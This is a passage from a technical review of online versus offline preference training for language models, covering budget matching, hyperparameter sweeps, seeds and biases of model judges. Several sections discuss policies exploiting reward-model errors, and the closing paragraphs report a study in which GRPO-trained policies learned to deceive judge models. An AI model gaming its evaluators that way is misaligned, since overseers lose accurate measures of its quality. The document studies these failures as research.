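Studies that vary only the age of the samples match most budgets automatically. In the staleness runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues, every policy generated, scored and trained on the same number of responses, so extra compute can't explain why fresher samples did better. Budgets are much harder to match between a fixed dataset and an online run. Few such comparisons from 2025 or 2026 equalize the number of labels, and no language-model study seems to equalize total FLOPs.

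*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* gives each method the same number of calls to an exact scorer. In protein prediction, online DPO's lead over offline DPO grew with the number of calls. Matching calls is sensible when the scorer is the scarce resource. However, batch size and the number of samples per round also affected results at large budgets, and the paper leaves a controlled study of these settings to later work.

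The largest label-matched comparison for language models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on up to 200,000 simulated human choices. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the choices, one per prompt. The offline arm collected all its choices on responses from the starting model, fitted a reward model to them and then optimized the policy. The online arms collected 64 choices at a time and updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch.

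The best online arm also selected which responses to compare. Its reward model had an ensemble of 100 small output networks. For each prompt, the arm sampled 16 responses and requested a choice between the two on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that the offline arm reached with 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

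The online arm generated about 32 responses for every label, 16 for the query and 16 for a further policy update, while the offline arm generated four. Counting operations as before and assuming equal response lengths, the online arm used roughly five to six times as much compute per label. But it needed only a tenth of the labels to reach the same win rate, so its total compute was probably a little over half of the offline arm's. The extra compute per label therefore doesn't cancel the online arm's advantage, at least at this level of performance.

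The cause of the tenfold saving is less clear. While optimizing its policy, the "offline" arm still sampled fresh responses from that policy and scored them with a fixed reward model, as PPO does, so it had on-policy responses but no new human choices during training. The online arm also trained on the best and worst of its candidates and added a small positive constant to each reward signal to prevent a late collapse. The saving is the combined effect of these differences. It is good evidence that new labels on well-chosen responses are more useful than the same number collected in advance, but it has little bearing on offline DPO.

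### OffSeeker and the cost of online research agents

For agents that search the web, the main constraint on training may be search fees rather than labels or processors, because each attempt at a task can involve many searches and page visits that search companies charge for. *OffSeeker* presents offline training as a way to avoid these charges. Its agent starts from Qwen3-8B, learns to imitate 33,000 stored research sessions and then trains with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs.

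The OffSeeker paper states in its title that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", and its main evidence is a table of scores on six research benchmarks. OffSeeker scores 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, against 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. But the systems in the table are not matched in data, base model or compute. Most of the other systems' scores come from other publications, whose agents were trained on different tasks and often started from different or larger models.

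The OffSeeker team ran its own tests of one online-trained agent of similar size, WebExplorer-8B. WebExplorer-8B scored higher on three benchmarks and OffSeeker on the other three, with averages of 36.2 and 35.9 respectively. This is a respectable result for offline training, but the two agents learned from different data, so the comparison can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker.

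Comparing the same agent before and after its final stage of training is more informative. The same table gives both scores for three systems. The figures below are gains in points over supervised fine-tuning alone on BrowseComp-ZH, its English counterpart BrowseComp, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

| System | Final stage | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
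| OffSeeker-8B | Offline DPO | +2.4 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| DeepDive-9B | Online reinforcement learning | −0.6 | +0.7 | Not reported |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Online reinforcement learning | +15.8 | +10.9 | +8.1 |

Online training improved DeepDive very little and WebSailor-v2 a great deal. WebSailor-v2's larger model, better tasks or longer training may explain the difference. OffSeeker had already reached 24.2 on BrowseComp-ZH by imitation, so most of its performance comes from the stored sessions, which proprietary models produced.

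*OffSeeker* also reports a 50-step GRPO run on its own tasks, starting from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The run cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 processors. The paper tracks the agent's score on a sample of BrowseComp-ZH but leaves the trained agent out of the main table. Testing it on all six benchmarks alongside a DPO agent trained from the same checkpoint would have given a closer comparison by removing the differences in base model and task source.

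The paper lists OffSeeker's search cost as zero, but that figure covers only training, not the production of its data. The tasks required an average of 11 tool calls, so the 33,000 sessions kept after filtering would have involved roughly 370,000 calls. If most were searches, they would have cost about as much as the GRPO run at the paper's price of $1 per 1,000. The discarded sessions and the attempts used to produce the preference pairs would add to that. A laboratory can avoid these costs by downloading the released data, but would have to pay them if it needed research sessions in a new field.

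## Hyperparameter tuning, checkpoint choice and random seeds

Compute and sample budgets usually cover only the runs that a team reports, but the team has often tried other learning rates, values of $\beta$ or training lengths and discarded the results. An arm that gets more of these attempts is more likely to find settings that suit it, which is a real improvement, but it is also more likely to get a lucky run.

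### The best of many equal settings

Two runs with identical settings seldom end with the same score, because the order of the data, the sampled responses and tiny numerical differences between processors all vary. Suppose a team tries $n$ settings that are in truth equally good, and the noise between runs is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best run then exceeds the average run by an expected

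$$\sigma\,n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

which is half the gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples, as calculated earlier for pair selection.

| Settings tried | Expected lead of the best run | Lead if noise is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85$\sigma$ | 1.3 points |
| 6 | 1.27$\sigma$ | 1.9 points |
| 18 | 1.82$\sigma$ | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51$\sigma$ | 3.8 points |

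An arm with 18 settings therefore gains an apparent 2.7 points over an equally good arm with one run. It also scores higher 95% of the time, because each of the 19 runs is equally likely to come first.

Trying 18 settings for each method cancels the bias from selecting the best run only if the two methods' runs are equally noisy. If one method's scores have a standard deviation of 2.3 points and the other's 0.6, the noisier method still gains about 3 points more from luck.

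Some settings are better than others, and a sweep is meant to find them. Suppose the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, in addition to the 1.5 points of noise. The best of 18 runs should then score about 6.1 points above the average, with 4.9 points coming from a better setting and 1.2 from luck. Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds removes the part due to luck but leaves the 4.9-point improvement. An arm that never had a sweep may still be missing a similar improvement, so new seeds alone don't make the comparison fair.

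Trying the same number of settings for each method does not mean spending equal effort on them. If an online run takes 12 times as long as an offline one, a team that divides its processor time equally between the two methods can try 12 offline settings for each online one. This is a legitimate benefit of faster training, provided that the team reruns the best setting.

### A sweep for the offline arm

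In the Google DeepMind experiment, Tang and colleagues swept hyperparameters only for the offline arm, trying 18 settings that combined three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths. This bias favoured the offline arm, which still performed worse.

The team took the online arm's single setting partly from earlier work that had tuned such methods extensively on summarization, and did not retune it for the other three datasets. The inherited tuning may have helped on summarization, but it can't explain the online arm's equally clear lead on helpfulness.

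A wide sweep can also miss the best values. The offline arm's baseline $\beta$ was 0.1, and the sweep added only 0.5 and 1, which both regularize more strongly. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned offline IPO in six combinations of model and task. The best $\beta$ was never above 0.05, and on Reddit summaries it was 0.005. At that value, IPO's target for the difference between the two log ratios is 100, compared with 5 at $\beta=0.1$.

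Weaker regularization might have improved the offline arm in the Google DeepMind experiment, though its policies were already drifting far enough for their win rates to fall. A smaller $\beta$ might also have helped the online arm. The models and training lengths differed too, so this is a reason to repeat the sweep over a wider range, but not evidence that the gap would close.

Swamy and colleagues used the hyperparameters tuned for offline DPO in both arms. Those settings may not suit responses from another source, so any resulting bias again favoured the offline arm.

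### The settings that PPO needed

PPO has more components than DPO, so a weak implementation can make online training look worse than it is. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) traces much of PPO's poor reputation in academic comparisons to weak implementations.

They made three changes to a plain version of PPO. First, they normalized advantages, rescaling the differences between actual and predicted scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each batch. They then increased the batch size from 64 responses to a default of 512. Finally, they replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights.

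The table shows results for CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels. A problem counts as solved if at least one of five generated programs passes its tests. In iterative DPO, the model generated the programs, and test results determined their labels.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
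| Plain PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

On introductory problems, iterative DPO leads plain PPO by 16 points, but PPO with all three additions leads iterative DPO by 10. The online learner and its source of responses were the same in both cases, so implementation alone reversed the result.

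PPO didn't always need these additions to beat DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, plain PPO scored 0.706 on a separate reward model, against 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. The additions raised PPO's score only to 0.718. But doubling PPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered its score to 0.629, below iterative DPO's.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly. They fixed its learning rate, swept the batch size and reported the best result. They also tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which made little difference. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, offline DPO solved nothing and wrote many meaningless fragments. They present this as a limit of DPO, but the model could solve some problems before training, so a score of zero could also mean that the run failed. Sweeping the learning rate would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

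### Choosing a checkpoint

Every run also produces a series of checkpoints, and picking the best one is another small sweep. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so picking the best of ten benefits less from luck than picking the best of ten separate runs. Xu and colleagues trained PPO on code for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest pass rate on validation problems. They trained DPO for only one epoch, because longer training had made it worse, so they had far fewer DPO checkpoints to choose from.

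For open-ended tasks, teams often pick the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score. If they also report that score, or evaluate with a judge that scores responses similarly, this selection method favours an online arm trained on the same reward model. The chosen checkpoint will have learned to get high scores from that reward model, including by exploiting its errors.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score can hurt the online arm when the final comparison uses an independent measure. Suppose the arm's reward-model score rises from 1.6 to 2.1 between two checkpoints while its true win rate falls from 60% to 57%. This rule selects the second checkpoint, whose win rate is three points lower. An offline policy that never trained on the reward model has less opportunity to exploit it, so its highest-scoring checkpoint may be closer to its true best.

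In offline runs, the loss and the accuracy on held-out pairs can be computed without generating text, but neither reliably shows how well the policy writes. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B with offline DPO at several values of $\beta$. The training curves and the validation results on data similar to the training set looked alike across these values, but scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, varied sharply. Only $\beta=0.01$ did fairly well, and some values left the policy below its SFT starting point. They were introducing a method that needs less tuning, so they had an interest in finding this sensitivity.

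Teams therefore generate responses from each candidate and have a labeler score them. This gives the "offline" arm feedback on its own responses, which offline training is supposed to do without. The feedback adds little information, since choosing among 18 settings with 10 checkpoints each gives at most $\log_2 180$, or about 7.5 bits, whereas an online run can receive up to one bit from every labelled pair.

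Testing all 180 candidates on 500 prompts to choose a final policy takes 90,000 responses, nearly as many as the online arm of *Humanline* generated during training. A study that reports zero sampling for its offline arm should say how it chose the final policy.

### The OXRL study

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one code base, OXRL, and did about 240 training runs. The runs covered eight algorithms on Qwen2.5-Instruct models of up to four sizes, 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and ablations. All the models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts, while SFT used the dataset's solutions.

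The three online methods, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO with different losses. SimPO is an offline loss without a reference model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and requires the preferred response's average to be higher by a set margin. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The strict columns count only answers in a prescribed format, and the last column accepts other formats.

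| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |
| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | Not run | Not run |
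| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. Noise between seeds can't explain this, because the worst of three SGRPO runs scored 7.9 points above the best of three DPO runs. But the two methods also use different losses, SGRPO has no KL penalty, and each SGRPO run took about 2.8 processor-hours, compared with about 0.33 for DPO. No run in the study isolates online sampling, so the gap can't be attributed to that alone. One of the 20 DPO variants is called "Online DPO", but the variants' short run times on a single processor suggest that it trained on stored pairs.

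SGRPO is also the best of three online methods. GSPO scored 9.5 points below DPO, and CISPO failed almost completely, though both results come from a checkpoint taken after the first of three epochs. If Li had implemented only GSPO, he would have found offline training ahead. At 0.5 billion parameters, even SGRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO.

Li ranks design decisions by the size of their effect: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for online versus offline training and 1 for the loss. The 9-point figure comes from one model size and one choice of online method. The 1-point figure is hard to reconcile with the 53-point range among the three online losses.

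### What changes with the task and the model size

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The five methods' scores had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but on MATH they all fell between 26.5% and 27.0%, with SGRPO 0.08 points ahead of DPO. On a test this size, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the new ranking on MATH is not statistically significant.

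None of the models trained on MATH problems. The result shows that the gains on GSM8K did not carry over to a harder test, which matters to anyone who hopes a model can learn general skills from one dataset. It doesn't show whether online training would beat offline training if both used MATH problems.

At 7 billion parameters, the ranking of the offline methods had almost reversed, with SimPO moving from last to first and SFT from first to last. Li attributes this to model size, but much of SimPO's rise comes from the format of its answers. Under flexible scoring, SimPO places fourth of five at this size, behind DPO, IPO and KTO, while SFT still falls to last. There were no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters, so the reversal doesn't show how the online lead changes with size.

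All the methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which may have favored some of them because a single value can work well for one loss and poorly for another. SimPO's other settings were a larger problem. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, yet gave SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 5. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's developers recommend a ratio of 0.5.

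To reach the margin, the winner's average log probability per token has to exceed the loser's by $\gamma/\beta$. At a ratio of 5, the winner's tokens must typically be $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the loser's, compared with 1.6 times at the recommended ratio. Fluent responses will almost never differ by a factor of 148, so the loss still weights pairs that the model already ranks correctly nearly as heavily as pairs it ranks incorrectly. SimPO's last place among the small models may therefore reflect its settings more than its design.

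The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, while the smaller models in the table trained all their weights. To check whether this mattered, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and got similar scores. But the starting model at that size scored 62.9% with flexible scoring and only 10.7% with strict scoring, so the strict scores in this check mostly measured formatting. Developers also tend to use higher learning rates with LoRA. SFT's gain of only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters could mean it barely trained the model.

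### A hidden seed and 20 variants of DPO

Li initially ran each offline method with three seeds and found almost no variation. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% every time. The PyTorch component that sets the order of the training data defaults to a seed of zero, and OXRL never passed it the run's own seed. The three runs therefore trained on the same data in the same order and were effectively repeats of one run.

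After Li fixed the fault, DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. All three are below the original figure, so the default order had happened to favor DPO. SimPO's average fell further, from 43.4% to 38.7%. With the original DPO score, SGRPO's lead over DPO would have been only 6.8 points. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs differed by four points, and most other methods were run only once.

Li also compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO, which raises the problem of multiple comparisons. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.26%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it scored 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that practitioners can use ordinary DPO, since no variant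 was significantly better.

Five seeds are too few to support that conclusion. DPO's scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If both groups were that noisy, the true difference would have to be about 4.6 points for an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 8 points for the corrected test. Li puts the detectable difference at 1 point, which can't be right given the reported noise.

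The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and DPOP scored 3.9 higher. If 19 variants were equally good, the top score should exceed the average by about 1.9 points by chance, so these gains may be real. The experiment can't determine whether they are, and finding no significant winner is weak evidence that losses are interchangeable.

Even the noise estimates are uncertain. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, a sign of the same fault. The test used greedy decoding, so identical models should give identical answers, yet accuracy varied across seeds for all 20 variants.

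### Offline losses after a common sweep

Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) put eight offline losses through the same two-stage pipeline and gave each a $\beta$ to tune. They usually tried at least six values of $\beta$ with up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 processor-days, compared with about 10 for OXRL.

Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. ASFT's gain was four times the lead that Swamy and colleagues found for the reward-model arm on similar data.

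After tuning, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on these summaries, and ASFT reached 87.2%. Each figure comes from 500 summaries and has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the top seven means little. The task is also easy, and win rates this close to 100% may hide differences between the losses.

A difference between pairwise and pointwise losses remained on harder tasks. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. With Llama-3.1-8B, the four pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise ones scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise losses would outscore all four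 pointwise ones with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce. Results with a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

Unequal sweeps don't explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment. The pairwise losses had between 7 and 24 settings and the pointwise ones between 24 and 36, so the pointwise losses should have benefited more from luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings, which reduces the influence of a single lucky run. Every pairwise loss still scored higher than every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2.0.

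Their experiments also cast doubt on SimPO's rise to first place in OXRL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and SimPO did best at a $\beta$ of 20, the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's. At that setting, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, against 83.0% for DPO. They started from a base model and generated answers with random sampling, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Li's, but the order of the two methods is reversed.

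Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across their models and tasks. The common default of 0.1 was at the top of that range, so it is risky to leave an offline arm at its defaults. Their study had no online arm, and they caution that their conclusions may not extend to online DPO.

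## Evaluation by model judges

Even a well-tuned offline arm can lose to an online one because of the judge. On open-ended tasks, the judge's preferences may overlap with those of the reward model that labelled the online arm's responses. The online policy was trained to score well on that reward model, so the judge may rate it higher because of these shared preferences rather than because its responses are better.

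### How a shared bias inflates the online lead

Suppose an answer has true quality $q$ and is $\ell$ hundred tokens longer than the starting model's average answer. The reward model and the judge both recognize quality, but each also gives some credit for length:

$$\text{reward score}=q+a\ell, \qquad \text{judge score}=q+b\ell.$$

Suppose the offline policy reaches a quality of 1.0 and its answers grow by 100 tokens, while the online policy reaches 1.2 and its answers grow by 400. At $a=0.3$, their reward scores are 1.3 and 2.4. The judge compares each policy with an opponent that has a quality of 1.0 and no extra length, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the differences in judge score into win rates.

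| Judge's credit per 100 tokens ($b$) | Offline win rate | Online win rate | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, as in the reward model | 57.4% | 80.2% | 22.8 points |
| 0.15 | 53.7% | 69.0% | 15.3 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 45.0% | −2.5 points |

The online policy's true lead is 5 points. The measured lead grows to more than 20 points when the judge shares the reward model's bias, and the offline policy scores higher when the judge slightly penalizes longer responses.

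Further online training can make this worse. If it adds another 300 tokens and lowers quality to 0.9, the reward score still rises from 2.4 to 3.0. The win rate rises to 88.1% with the biased judge but falls to 47.5% with the unbiased one. An offline policy can also learn from biased labels to write longer answers, but the labeler never scores those answers, so the bias has less chance to build up.

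The size of the inflation follows from the KL-penalized objective. Suppose that quality and length are independent under the reference model and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The best policy raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average length by $a/\beta$, so the judge measures a gain of $(1+ab)/\beta$ and overstates the true gain by a factor of $1+ab$. If both arms optimize the same reward with different strength, this factor multiplies the lead but doesn't change its sign unless $ab$ is below −1. If one arm gains more length per unit of quality than the other, as in the table, the sign can change too.

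Besides length, judges and reward models may also give credit for headings, bulleted lists or a confident tone. If the reward model gives credit $a_k$ to feature $k$ and the judge gives $b_k$, the factor becomes $1+\sum_k a_k b_k$. Even a strongly biased judge adds little to the lead if its biases are unrelated to the reward model's, because the products tend to cancel. A judge built from the same model as the labeler has $b_k$ close to $a_k$ for every feature, including unmeasured ones, so the products all add up.

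### Two judges in the Meta experiments

In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the reward model Athene-RM-8B labelled the responses, and two versions of GPT-4 judged the finished policies.

| Benchmark | Judge | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Online lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-1106 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 29.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4o | 39.4 | 62.8 | 23.4 |
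| Arena-Hard | GPT-4-1106 | 38.3 | 60.1 | 21.8 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4o | 38.2 | 50.4 | 12.2 |

The headings of the two middle columns in the paper's table seem to be swapped. A later table gives 62.8 as the AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o, and the format of the error margins also suggests a swap, so the figures above assume one. If the printed headings are correct, the leads of 23.4 and 21.8 should be exchanged.

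Online DPO leads in all four rows by much more than the sampling error, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the two judges' estimates of the lead differ by 9.6 points, more than four times the standard error implied by the paper's margins. On AlpacaEval, they differ by 6.5 points, a little over twice the standard error.

In the Arena-Hard rows, the two judges gave the offline policy almost the same score, but their scores for the online policy differed by 9.7 points. One would expect this if online training had exploited a preference that Athene-RM-8B shares more with GPT-4-1106 than with GPT-4o. However, the judges also disagreed about the starting model, which scored 21.3 with GPT-4-1106 and 27.8 with GPT-4o, so the gain from offline training was also larger under GPT-4-1106. That judge's scores may be more sensitive to any change that preference training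 brings, whether real or cosmetic.

Smaller gaps reversed when the judge changed. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led GRPO by 5.1 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge but trailed it by 3.9 points with GPT-4o. The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online 8-billion-parameter policy beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 19.3 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 6.0 points on Arena-Hard.

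Changing the judge can affect scores much less than it did in the Meta study, where two judges differed by 20.3 points on the online policy's AlpacaEval score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied only the judging of two commercial models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the overall score by 0.2 points, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0. Training against a reward model may widen the disagreement between judges, although the two studies also used different models, judges and benchmark versions.

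### What length control corrects

Lanchantin and colleagues name three ways to counter the growth in answer length during online training: using a reward model with less length bias, adding a length penalty to the loss, and choosing checkpoints by a length-normalized reward. They used only the last, which affects which checkpoint is selected but doesn't stop training from rewarding length.

Their AlpacaEval figures also include a length correction at the evaluation stage, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression for each policy that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the policy and the difference in length between the policy's answer and the baseline's. It then sets the length difference to zero, predicts the choice again for every prompt and averages the predictions.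 The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

In the small model above, this procedure recovers the true quality gap if a policy's longer answers are no better or worse than its shorter ones. The correction can be large. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on its own samples than after training on static data, and the table shows by how much.

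| Loss and amount of training | Uncorrected lead | Length-controlled lead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one round | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| DPO, two rounds | 26.2 | 16.7 |
| SLiC-HF, one round | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| SLiC-HF, two rounds | 28.0 | 11.3 |

Before the correction, the two losses seem to give very similar estimates of the value of a model's own samples, but afterward one round of SLiC-HF shows hardly any benefit.

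The corrected figure isn't always more accurate. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval questions in three ways, and people and a GPT-4 judge compared the answers with a baseline. People also compared them with baseline answers of similar length.

| GPT-4's answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
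|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Against the usual baseline, the uncorrected judge's win rate was within about 5 points of the human win rate, and the correction moved it further away. But a length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so the last column is the fairer standard. By that standard, the correction improved the judge's estimate in every row. It still overcorrected for the answers written for quality, putting them slightly below the baseline even though people preferred them at similar length. Some of their extra length presumably carried useful content, and the regression removed the credit for that content along with the credit for length.

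If online training lengthens answers by making them more complete, length control can hide a real gain. It also doesn't correct for any other stylistic bias. And if nearly all of a policy's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the win rate predicted at equal length is extrapolated from very little data. Reporting both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with average lengths, at least shows how much the result depends on the correction.

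### Judges related to the labeler

A judge may have more in common with a labeler than a bias toward long responses. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. They then compared these student models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using each pair's two teacher models as judges.

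Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges, as a percentage of that average. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges has a score of 20%. The final figure is the average of the two students' scores.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. The bias can be large, but it doesn't appear for every pair of judges. The team then varied how the judge was related to the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

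| Judge's relation to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| Taught the model that wrote the responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series as the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a comparison of alignment methods. The student was trained first on human-written answers and then on DPO pairs that the judge had labeled, so the judge's preferences could influence it only through the labels. The score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% with the related judge and 47.4% with the other. This is much lower than the scores from imitation, but the experiment used only one fixed set of pairs. Leakage could be larger in an online arm, where the judge repeatedly labels new responses from a model that has already adapted to its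 preferences.

Part of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, yet a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. On comparisons with human labels, the gap between errors in favour of related models and errors against them was 17.8 points. Prompting the judge to be less biased did not reduce the gap (18.3 points), but calibration on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

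Researchers have become more cautious about the size of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a gold judgement of each answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identifies another confound, which is that a judge that got a hard question wrong may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. It therefore tests whether the judge chooses its own wrong answers more often than it chooses wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

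Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made the selections they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Comparisons of online and offline policies normally don't tell the judge which policy wrote each output, so this bias should matter little there. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for a preference for other models from the judge's family, using judges that never score their own outputs.

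Self-preference also fails to explain the Meta results. The usual opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0 is GPT-4-1106, so when it was also the judge, it compared each policy's answers with its own. Self-preference should have lowered both policies' win rates, but both rates were much higher with GPT-4-1106 as judge than with GPT-4o.

None of these studies appears to compare online with offline training directly. A suitable experiment would train an online and an offline model with the same labeler, then score both with the labeler, another model from its family and an unrelated model. If leakage inflates the online model's lead, the lead should be largest with the labeler, smaller with the related model and smallest with the unrelated one.

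### Unrelated judges, human raters and gold models

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the labeler. Guo and colleagues did this, though their labeler, PaLM 2-L, and their judge, Gemini Pro, both came from Google. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share its biases.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that this precaution can fail badly. They used gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, and trained policies with GRPO against those smaller judges. When the smaller judge scored without reasoning first, the policy's reward kept rising while its gold score eventually fell. This is ordinary over-optimization, and it was visible in the gold scores.

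When the smaller judge reasoned before scoring, the policies also earned high gold scores. But the researchers read the answers and found that these policies had learned to deceive judges instead of helping users. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

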